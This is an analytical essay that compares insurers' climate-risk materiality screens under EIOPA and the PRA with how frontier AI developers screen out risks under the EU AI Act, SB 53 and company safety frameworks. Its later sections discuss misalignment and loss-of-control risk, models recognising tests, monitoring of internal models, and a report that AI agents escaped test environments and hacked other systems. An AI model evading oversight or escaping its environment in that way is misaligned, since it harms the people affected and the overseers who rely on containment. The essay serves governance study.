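| | EIOPA's Opinion | SS5/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding on materiality | Qualitative and quantitative analysis that considers future physical risk | Similar, but with some scenario analysis, which can be simple |
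| If the risk is material | At least two long-term scenarios, on either side of 2°C | More scenario work for larger or more exposed firms, which choose their own scenarios |
| If the risk is immaterial | No long-term scenarios | The insurer can leave climate scenarios out of the stress tests in its ORSA |
| Reasons for calling it immaterial | In the ORSA report | Available if the supervisor asks |

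The PRA expects an insurer to form some view of a warmer future before it can stop assessing climate risk. This directly addresses the circularity in the materiality screen, because an insurer that would have wrongly dismissed the risk has at least a chance to notice.

EIOPA's and the PRA's approaches differ less in practice for an insurer that follows EIOPA's advice properly, because EIOPA also wants the screen to consider future hazards and its guidance includes a simple form of scenario analysis. The PRA's version mostly helps with insurers that would otherwise look only at past claims and current flood maps.

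EIOPA is stricter than the PRA about which scenarios an insurer must examine once it reaches scenario analysis. For small or less exposed firms, the PRA describes one exercise using a plausible climate scenario and a sensitivity analysis. The choice of scenario can greatly affect the result. In the Bank of England's 2021 exercise, a firm that tested only early action by governments would have found about half the investment loss it faced if governments took no further action. A good sensitivity analysis should show how much the result depended on that choice, though.

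A firm that cannot carry out appropriate scenario analysis, or has decided not to develop advanced methods, should instead show that it has another way to understand future climate risks. This is reasonable for a tiny insurer with no modellers. But the PRA does not say what alternatives are acceptable, so much depends on how sceptical the supervisor is.

### What the PRA left to firms

The PRA received 59 responses to its consultation, and 18 of them commented on the definition of materiality. Many asked for guidance on thresholds, especially for smaller firms, while others wanted to set their own. Respondents also asked how much documentation they would need to justify calling a risk immaterial.

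The PRA set no minimum expectations, so that firms could scale their response to their own risks. It also gave no materiality threshold, and it left out case studies because it thought they could quickly become outdated. For practical examples, it referred firms to the Climate Financial Risk Forum, an industry group that the Bank of England and another UK regulator set up in 2019.

The PRA described a good materiality assessment rather than setting a threshold. The assessment should be reasonable and proportionate, with proper governance, and supervisors may ask for the evidence behind it and the basis for any exclusions. The criteria are sensible, but two competent people could easily disagree about whether a particular assessment meets them.

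Even without a common threshold, the PRA could have asked each insurer to write down its own, as EIOPA proposed in its 2024 draft standards. In SS5/25, the PRA does tell firms to document the criteria they use to decide which clients, investments and policyholders need an individual climate assessment, but it gives no equally clear instruction for the overall decision on whether climate risk is material.

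Firms also do not have to enter immaterial risks in the risk register. This keeps the register short, but the main document the board approves need not show which risks managers dismissed. The PRA still wants managers to report the outcome of the assessment as well as the register, and to tell the board when a material risk becomes immaterial. A director could therefore ask about exclusions, but might not know that a particular risk had been considered.

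The PRA added that a board's involvement should be proportionate to the material risks the firm has identified. But a firm that screens risks poorly will identify fewer of them, so its board will spend less time on climate risk. Periodic reviews help only if someone re-examines the risks the firm excluded.

Firms persuaded the PRA to relax some of its draft expectations. It had proposed that they use conservative proxies when they lacked adequate data, much as Woods had told them in 2022. Under the final version, they need only choose "appropriate" proxies and keep the weaknesses in mind. If an insurer had no flood data for a fifth of the homes it covers, a conservative proxy would treat those homes as high-risk until the insurer learned more, which would give it a good reason to find the data. An appropriate proxy might assign them the regional average, which could leave the insurer with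 little reason to do so.

The PRA also made reverse stress tests optional. Some respondents had argued that the tests cost too much and were of little use for managing risk, but the PRA still thinks they can help firms test the point at which climate risk becomes material.

The river-valley insurer shows how a reverse test could do this without a climate model. It expects flood claims of €2 million a year and has €20 million of spare capital. If its other claims were as expected and reinsurance paid nothing, one year with €22 million of flood claims would use up that capital. The board could then ask how likely such a year is today, and how much more likely it would be in a warmer climate. Even a rough answer might be more useful than a label such as "medium impact".

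Other respondents wanted the PRA to ask for more. Twenty said the proposals did not adequately address how firms' own activities contribute to climate change. The PRA kept its focus on keeping firms safe and protecting policyholders, so a UK insurer can still find climate risk immaterial to itself even if its business adds to the risk for others.

### Follow-up and enforcement

EIOPA said national supervisors should follow up on the unexplained differences between countries. It also planned workshops where supervisors would share their experience and methods, focusing on the practical side of supervising ORSAs. The workshops could help if some of the variation comes from differences in what supervisors accept. But EIOPA's statement on the 2024 exercise sets no deadline for the follow-up and gives no example of a supervisor making an insurer redo its assessment.

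Ireland's central bank has gone further, reviewing insurers' materiality assessments in two rounds. It chose a new group of insurers for the second round, which allowed it to check more of the market. But because the groups were different, the two rounds cannot show whether insurers in the first group improved after receiving feedback.

Supervisors can also impose a capital add-on, which is capital an insurer must hold on top of its normal requirement. The PRA says it would consider one if it judged the standard formula inadequate for a particular insurer and judged that making the insurer develop its own model would be inappropriate or had not worked.

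A capital add-on is an awkward remedy when an insurer has poor grounds for finding climate risk immaterial. The PRA would need to show that the insurer's capital requirement was inadequate, and a badly reasoned ORSA does not prove that. The requirement also covers losses over one year, while the dispute may be about losses over the next thirty years. An add-on is more relevant to an insurer with long-term obligations, such as annuities, because new information about distant losses can change the value of those obligations within the year.

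The climate article of the amended Solvency II Directive applies from 30 January 2027. Supervisors will then be able to cite it when they challenge an insurer that did not screen for material climate risk, but they will still have to argue about what counts as material.

In the UK, firms had until 3 June 2026 to compare their practices with SS5/25 and plan how to close any gaps, though they did not have to close them by then. The PRA had promised not to ask for evidence of these reviews before that date. If it asks now, a firm should be able to show that its timetable is credible and ambitious.

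These internal reviews are also self-assessments, since each firm judges how well it assesses its own climate risk. An insurer with a weak screen could fail to notice the weakness when it reviews itself, until a supervisor asks for the evidence.

The stress test that Hughes reported in November 2026 does not settle whether the reviews worked. A general insurer can have enough capital to survive a test even if its reasons for calling climate risk immaterial are poor, and it could do badly because of something unrelated even if those reasons are good.

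### More analysis or better conclusions?

Insurers are analysing climate risk more than they used to, even allowing for the differences between EIOPA's two samples. At most 13% of the ORSAs in the first sample referred to climate scenarios, while most insurers in the second used them. Mentions of climate risk in Luxembourg's ORSAs also rose sharply.

Supervisors probably caused some of this change. In Luxembourg, the number of life insurers that mentioned climate risk rose sharply in 2021, the year EIOPA issued its Opinion, although most of the new mentions were brief. The PRA believes that UK firms built up their climate capabilities partly in response to its 2019 expectations. But insurers also had new international standards to follow and better scenarios to work with, and neither supervisor compared these insurers with similar ones that had received no guidance.

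A rise in scenario use does not reveal what happened to immateriality findings. The table shows 100 invented insurers before and after their supervisor issues guidance:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Run climate scenarios | 13 | 60 |
| Recognise the risk but run no scenarios | 57 | 10 |
| Call the risk immaterial | 30 | 30 |

Scenario use has more than quadrupled, but the same 30 insurers could still be calling the risk immaterial for the same reasons. All the progress would then have come from companies that already accepted that the risk existed. Something like this may have happened in Europe, because many insurers without scenarios in 2019 had recognised climate risk in general terms. EIOPA's published results don't show whether it did.

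Fewer immateriality findings would not prove better judgement either. A legal-expenses insurer with very little exposure might call the risk material to avoid an argument with its supervisor, then spend money analysing two scenarios without learning anything useful. Its supervisor would see more analysis and one fewer immateriality finding, although the insurer's original finding was correct.

Better evidence would be that climate analysis changes what insurers do. EIOPA found some signs of this in 2024, as more insurers linked their assessments to specific management actions. But it also found that some insurers took only limited account of even their material climate risks in strategy and capital planning. It blamed data gaps, uncertain models and a poor fit with how insurers plan their business.

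If the screen is working well, similar insurers should also reach more similar conclusions. Three years after the Opinion, EIOPA still found countries with comparable exposures and different materiality outcomes, so the Opinion had not closed the gap. EIOPA did not publish an equivalent comparison for 2019, so we can't tell whether the gap had narrowed or widened since then.

Bank of England staff checked more directly in the 2021 exercise by comparing insurers' projections of UK losses with the staff's own estimates. They found that even large insurers that had run the scenarios could project losses that were far too low. A supervisor could similarly check insurers that call climate risk immaterial by applying the same scenarios to all their portfolios and counting how many of the conclusions the results support.

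## Where do AI rules and company safety frameworks let developers screen out a risk themselves?

A frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, can avoid addressing a risk in three ways. It can train a model with too little computing power for the law to cover it. It can leave a type of risk, such as political manipulation, off the list of risks it tests for. Or it can test a model and find it below a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards.

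Leaving out a type of risk has a much wider effect than finding one model below a threshold. A company that finds a model cannot give serious help with biological weapons still has to check its next model, but if it takes biological weapons off its list of risks, it stops testing for them in every later model, however capable, until someone puts them back.

### Which models the law covers

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model passes this threshold or the developer learns that it will. In its notification, the developer can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk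 because of its specific characteristics. A company that wasted most of its computing power on poor data might argue that its model is far weaker than others of the same size.

The Commission decides whether the argument is good enough. If it agrees, the developer no longer has to evaluate the model for systemic risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents or meet the Act's cybersecurity standard. The developer still has the ordinary duties, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. An insurer can use its exemption without anyone's approval.

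The European Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as their capabilities and number of users. A developer can ask it to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and with new evidence.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets a threshold ten times as high, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of its catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's law closely, also uses the 10^26 threshold.

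Many of the latest models may fall below that figure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). If he counted operations as the two states do, the states' duties for individual models do not apply to most of that year's Claude models.

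These laws may still apply to Anthropic as a company. A company becomes a frontier developer under California's law by training just one model above the threshold, and "most" does not rule out that Anthropic has done so. It would then still need to publish a framework, but the law would not require the framework to cover its smaller models.

A fixed compute threshold also covers less over time if developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose a model needs 10^26 operations today and efficiency triples every year:

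*10^26 ÷ 3^t = 10^25, so t ≈ 2.1 years*

After about two years, a company could train an equally capable model without reaching even the EU's threshold. The Commission could still designate that model, but California has no such power and would have to change its definition.

Companies may test smaller models anyway. Anthropic's policy covers all its publicly released models, and OpenAI's main safety framework does not depend on a legal compute threshold. But a company can change its own policy much more easily than it can change the law.

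### Which risks go on the list

The EU gives developers a minimum list. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, every developer that signs must assess four risks for each model with systemic risk:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
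- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- loss of human control over the model
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

The developer must then look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights. It decides which of these to assess, but must describe the process in a report to the Commission's AI Office, which can challenge it. A developer that signs the Code can therefore screen out these other risks, but not the first four.

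OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets EU and Californian law, lists exactly those four. OpenAI may have looked for others and found none that qualified, but the public list gives no sign that the open-ended part of the exercise added anything.

California law defines which risks count as catastrophic. They include expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading human control. A single incident must also be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Manipulation is not on the list, and harm that accumulates over many small incidents would not count.

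Companies decide which risks to list in their own frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) set five criteria for tracking a risk, which the next part examines. Three types of risk qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI defines harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under California's law but too small to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

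Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no comparable criteria for including a risk. It names four dangers that the company's regular risk reports must always cover: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems with harmful goals, and automated research. Each report must explain how Anthropic chose the risks it assessed. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic sets no separate threshold for cyberattacks in this policy.

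Anthropic also tests for only part of one of its four listed dangers. It is concerned about AI greatly speeding up research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now it tests only for AI research. It reasons that AI systems are probably strongest in that field and that the ability is easier to measure there. This is a sensible place to start, but a reassuring result on AI research would be weak evidence about weapons research.

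In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. It added harmful manipulation to the framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own.

### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risks. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. On paper, OpenAI could therefore have held back a model solely because it remained too persuasive after safeguards.

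In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company announced that it would handle persuasion elsewhere. It wrote that persuasion did not fit its criteria and referred to its definition of severe harm, but it did not go through the five criteria one by one. Persuasion has a better case on some than on others:

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | The case for persuasion |
|---|---|---|
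| Plausible | A causal path to severe harm | Fairly good: a campaign could incite violence or discourage vaccination |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Mixed: researchers can measure changed opinions, but not easily what follows from them |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Weak: it is hard to attribute so much harm to persuasion |
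| Net new | Not possible with the tools of 2021 at the same scale or cost | Fairly good: propaganda is old, but cheap personal conversations with millions of people are new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot repair | Mixed: opinions often change slowly, but an election is hard to rerun |

Each criterion has a purpose, since a company can't test for a danger it can't measure, and tracking every conceivable harm would leave less time for the worst ones. But the criteria also exclude some risks for reasons unrelated to their size. A harm that builds up over ten years could be enormous and still fail the last criterion if society had a feasible remedy, even if no one used it.

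OpenAI gave other reasons too. It already prohibited using its products to manipulate political views, and it investigated influence operations. It also thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as labels showing where online content came from. It had joined an industry group working on such labels and supported state bills on the subject.

There is a good argument for this approach. An influence campaign's success depends on fake accounts, money and an audience, none of which are present in a test before release. OpenAI can see much more by monitoring how people use the model. It was also still studying how persuasive its models were.

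However, OpenAI's other measures did not replace the tracked category for persuasion that it had removed. The ban on political manipulation is aimed at users who break the rules. A tracked category defines when a model is too dangerous to release without better safeguards, and after April 2025 OpenAI's framework had no such threshold for persuasiveness.

OpenAI also stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons, partly because it could not study them fully without classified information. But unlike persuasion, these risks were moved to a list of "research categories". OpenAI committed to develop its understanding of them, work on tests and review the evidence periodically, and it could have made the same commitments for persuasion.

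Fortune reported that some experts praised OpenAI for publishing the new framework voluntarily and for making the risk categories clearer. Others had concerns, including Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee.

Later evidence makes it harder to argue that AI persuasion is weak. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations show that people acted on what they heard, rather than only reporting a different opinion.

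This strengthens the case on three criteria, that the danger is plausible, that researchers can measure the ability and that it is new, but it does not show that persuasion could kill thousands of people. OpenAI could accept every result in the study and still exclude persuasion, because the disagreement is largely about which harms are severe enough to include.

The EU's Code of Practice then required OpenAI to put manipulation back on a list of risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation with the other three risks, but in much less detail. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of the other three and sets risk tiers for each, but it does neither for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It still thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

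The Code leaves developers some room to screen out a risk themselves. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they commit to "ultimately" estimating the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk. OpenAI acknowledged the risk of manipulation again because of the mandatory list, but a year after dropping it, the company had not published a level at which a model would be too manipulative to release.

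### How a company finds a model below a threshold

OpenAI runs a set of automated evaluations on a new frontier model before release. For each evaluation, it decides in advance which score would suggest that the model may have reached one of two thresholds. The lower threshold, "High", means that the model could significantly increase an existing danger, and the higher one, "Critical", means that it could create a new kind of danger.

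The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders. If the scores are low enough, the group may conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend no further action. If the group has doubts, it can ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee.

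OpenAI strengthens this process by testing a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests and giving it the best available tools. It also treats each result as a minimum, because someone may later get more out of the same model. If the threshold is 60% and a model scores 55%, better tools could take it over the threshold three months after release. OpenAI says it reassesses its tests when methods improve, but its framework gives no number for how far below the threshold a score must be.

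The quality of the tests matters at least as much as the procedure. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework contains little about the tests, so readers have to look at the reports OpenAI publishes with each model. The critique also expresses moderate concern about where OpenAI set the thresholds, especially for cyberattacks.

OpenAI can also decide that a model doesn't need the full process. The framework covers releases with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address, and the Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases. If OpenAI adapts a model it has found to be below the High threshold, the new version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant jump in ability.

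OpenAI does not always resolve uncertainty about a risk in its own favor. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It tightened its safeguards before it was sure. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold.

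OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. Both followed the evidence about Astra and a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used. Not all of this resulted from the threshold, but it gives an idea of how much delay and extra computing a developer could avoid by judging a model safe enough to need less protection.

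Anthropic's most complicated threshold is the one for automated AI research. A company could meet it in either of two ways:

1. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
2. The company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make training three times as efficient, which gives a ninefold improvement. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one:

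*9 × 9 = 81*

Applying this test takes a lot of judgement, and two careful teams could disagree about the same figures. Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI would have improved without significant help from AI, and then how much of any acceleration came from automation rather than other causes, such as more staff.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic told US investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the first is about the company's research and the second is about a single model.

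Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a risk report covers a model that crosses this threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information. If the company as a whole has crossed the threshold but no model in the report has, Anthropic could argue that the requirement does not yet apply.

The two companies also divide up the decisions differently:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
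|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who oversees the decision | A committee of the board | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board |
| When outsiders check | When OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and a suitable evaluator is available | In the case just described, or if the Trust asks |

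At Anthropic, the board and the Trust normally learn of the decision after the two executives have made it. The company needs the board's and the Trust's approval for the risk report only if its case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review and must approve the reviewers.

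Crossing a threshold now has fewer automatic consequences at Anthropic. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the company originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It therefore has less reason to find that a model falls below a threshold, but finding that a model is above one also provides less protection.

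Google DeepMind sets an alert level for its tests, meant to flag a model before it reaches a dangerous capability and early enough to cover the gap until the next round of testing. The company itself chooses both the tests and the alert level.

The Code of Practice also lets a developer reduce the work by comparing a model with an earlier one. A developer that can show its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied does not need independent outside evaluators. It can also be excused from publishing summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

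The comparison uses benchmark scores and features such as the models' design. It makes sense for a small update, since a second full evaluation would probably find nothing new. But the benchmarks have to be hard enough, because if the old model scores 98% and the new one 99%, they may look equally capable even when the new one is much better at harder tasks. Developers usually have the necessary information only about their own models, so in most cases a company will compare its new model with a reference model that it also built.

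### Models that stay inside the company

A developer may use a powerful model in its own research for months before releasing it, or may never release it. Tests done just before release would come too late to cover those months of internal use, and would never happen if the model isn't released.

SB 53 partly covers internal use. A large developer must explain in its framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send summaries of any such assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The provisions on internal use in New York's RAISE Act are modelled on these. Neither state has to approve the developer's conclusions, though California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million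 if a company breaks the law or fails to follow its own framework.

These provisions have the same compute threshold as the rest of the law, so they would not cover an internal model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. OpenAI applies the process in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to models it has released and, "in some cases", to internal ones, for risks from circumventing oversight. In California's law, that risk is only one example of what developers must consider. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework goes further in one respect by covering AI agents used only inside the company if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones.

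Anthropic includes an unreleased model in its risk reports if it decides that the model could pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than those it has already reported on. It gives itself 30 days from that decision to publish an analysis. The rule covers at least any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. For models used less extensively, Anthropic has to judge the risk before it knows whether it must publish an assessment of it, which is much the same circularity that insurers face.

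OpenAI has already had to widen its criteria for what it monitors internally. Until the summer of 2026, it concentrated on the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. After the Hugging Face incident and the first evidence about Astra, it extended monitoring to all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement-learning runs for models at or above the level of Sol, an earlier model. It now monitors every use of Astra with tools.

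## Would the screen be a loophole for AI developers, and would the insurance remedies close it?

AI developers can dismiss a risk too early for much the same reasons as insurers, and doing so can save them more. Most of the remedies supervisors have tried on insurers would also help with AI. But these remedies work only if someone outside the company can check its evidence, and so far outsiders mostly see what developers choose to show them.

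### Has anyone made this comparison?

Several authors have compared AI developers with banks. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) argues that AI governance has two problems that bank regulation had before the 2008 financial crisis: discovering a risk does not mean that anyone acts on it, and reviewing models one by one does not control risks that build up across the whole industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has likened outside evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, in an essay quoted by Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

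*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) describes a failure of self-assessment. Before 2008, even banks that later failed reported capital levels that showed no sign of trouble. Banking authorities have since moved from banks' internal models towards simple capital buffers.

No published work seems to compare insurers' own climate assessments with AI developers' risk assessments. This comparison is therefore new, and nobody has yet had the chance to criticise it.

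### Why the weakness carries over

An insurer decides whether it needs to run climate scenarios and pays for them if it does, just as a frontier AI developer decides whether a model needs stronger safeguards and pays for those. The developer has more at stake. An insurer that finds climate risk material has to do some extra analysis, while OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run, partly because of what it had learned about Astra.

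Developers also choose their own thresholds. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), which compares developers' frameworks with international standards for risk management, finds that the frameworks often don't give reasons for their thresholds and often don't explain how a test result translates into the probability and severity of harm.

Developers can also change their thresholds. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company updated two of them, for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, between the two risk reports it published in 2026. It may have had good reasons, but when a company changes both its models and its thresholds between reports, a reader who sees "below the threshold" in each has to check what the threshold was each time.

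AI developers have even less evidence about their risks than insurers do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on tests of its behaviour only because training taught it to. An insurer without flood data can buy a flood model that other companies have used for years, but AI developers have no equivalent.

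### Where the comparison breaks down

The ORSA assesses losses to the insurer. An insurer that wrongly dismisses a serious flood risk could go bankrupt, so it has its own reasons to get the answer right. But if an AI model helped someone carry out a biological attack, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company that developed it.

Suppose a developer is worth €50 billion, and each year its model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing €500 billion of damage. The owners can lose no more than the company is worth:

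*expected yearly cost to society = 0.001 × €500bn = €500m*

*expected yearly cost to the owners = 0.001 × €50bn = €50m*

A safeguard that removed the risk for €100 million a year would be well worth the money to society, but the owners would lose money on it. A developer's self-assessment therefore needs more outside checking than an insurer's. AI rules at least define risk by the harm to the public, so a developer cannot excuse itself by saying a danger is immaterial to its own finances.

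AI also changes much faster than the climate. Insurers must repeat the ORSA at least once a year, while Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Even that may be too slow, because the company can develop a more capable model between reports. But because AI changes so fast, a developer that wrongly decides a model is harmless may find out within months, whereas nobody can check a 30-year flood forecast for decades.

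An insurer that finds climate risk immaterial can stop analysing it, but a developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice must consider the Code's four listed risks again for each new model the Code covers.

Finally, AI supervisors have few companies to compare. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers that had published such policies. EIOPA's sample in 2024 probably contained about 580 insurers.

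### METR's review of Anthropic

METR is a California nonprofit that tests frontier AI models and reviews developers' safety claims. It has no legal powers, but its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is probably the closest the AI industry has come to having a supervisor challenge a finding that a risk is immaterial.

In August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on goals their developer did not intend) as "low", up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE reported that the company attributed the change to cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

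Anthropic based its case on eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that undiscovered severe misalignment was very unlikely to be present throughout a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from much of what remained. It also listed weaknesses in the case, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so the review is not independent.

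In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review. It redacted nothing, and METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

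METR's reviewers agreed that the risk was low. This was their best guess, and they based it mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well.

In insurance terms, METR accepted that the company had little exposure, but did not accept that its reinsurance would cover the loss. This matters because Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable, so its exposure will grow, whereas a legal-expenses insurer may still have little to fear from floods in ten years' time. METR's agreement therefore applies to the models of July 2026 and gives little reassurance about later ones.

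Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

An invented example shows why that second doubt is so serious. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. The company's method gives the answer "low" 90% of the time when the risk really is low, but also 70% of the time when it is high. After the method gives the answer "low", the chance that the risk is high is still:

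*(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 16%*

If the method missed only 10% of high risks, the same answer would lower the chance that the risk is high to about 3%. Readers need to know how often the method misses high risks before they can be reassured by its result.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these examples led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have been too reassured about the monitoring.

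### A result just below the threshold

METR had much more access when it reviewed another part of the same report, on automated research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

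This is like the invented insurer with a threshold of 5% of own funds and a loss of 4.9%. Saying that the result is below the threshold may be accurate, but the reader would learn more from the number.

The uncertainty was also far larger than the gap. In a separate assessment of Anthropic's progress up to October, METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a speed-up of 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. Nobody can tell from such figures whether the true value is above or below two, so the result depends on what the company does when it is unsure. With Astra, OpenAI tightened its safeguards before it knew that the model had reached the threshold. An insurer that followed this rule would treat climate risk as material until it had good evidence otherwise.

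### What the European Commission can enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts for an evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code.

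The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Such a company would hardly notice California's maximum penalty of $1 million.

The powers have limits, though. The Code of Practice is voluntary, so a developer can refuse to sign it and try to show compliance with the Act another way. The Commission may also struggle to apply its powers to models that a company hasn't released. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers internal testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

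The Commission may soon have to decide how strictly to judge a developer's reasons for dismissing a risk. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, after they disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Until it has decided some cases, its strictness will be hard to predict.

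### Written reasons for each exclusion

If developers had to write down why they excluded each risk, they could not quietly drop one. When OpenAI dropped persuasion, it would have had to explain which of its five criteria the risk did not meet and why, and outsiders could have challenged its reasons.

Written reasons can also expose careless work. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report in May, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions were too coarse and poorly framed. From the report alone, it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but it agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

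This remedy takes little work, since a company that has thought about a risk should need only a few pages to explain why it left that risk out. The Commission's AI Office can already challenge the reasons that signatories of the Code give, whereas California does not have to approve a developer's reasoning.

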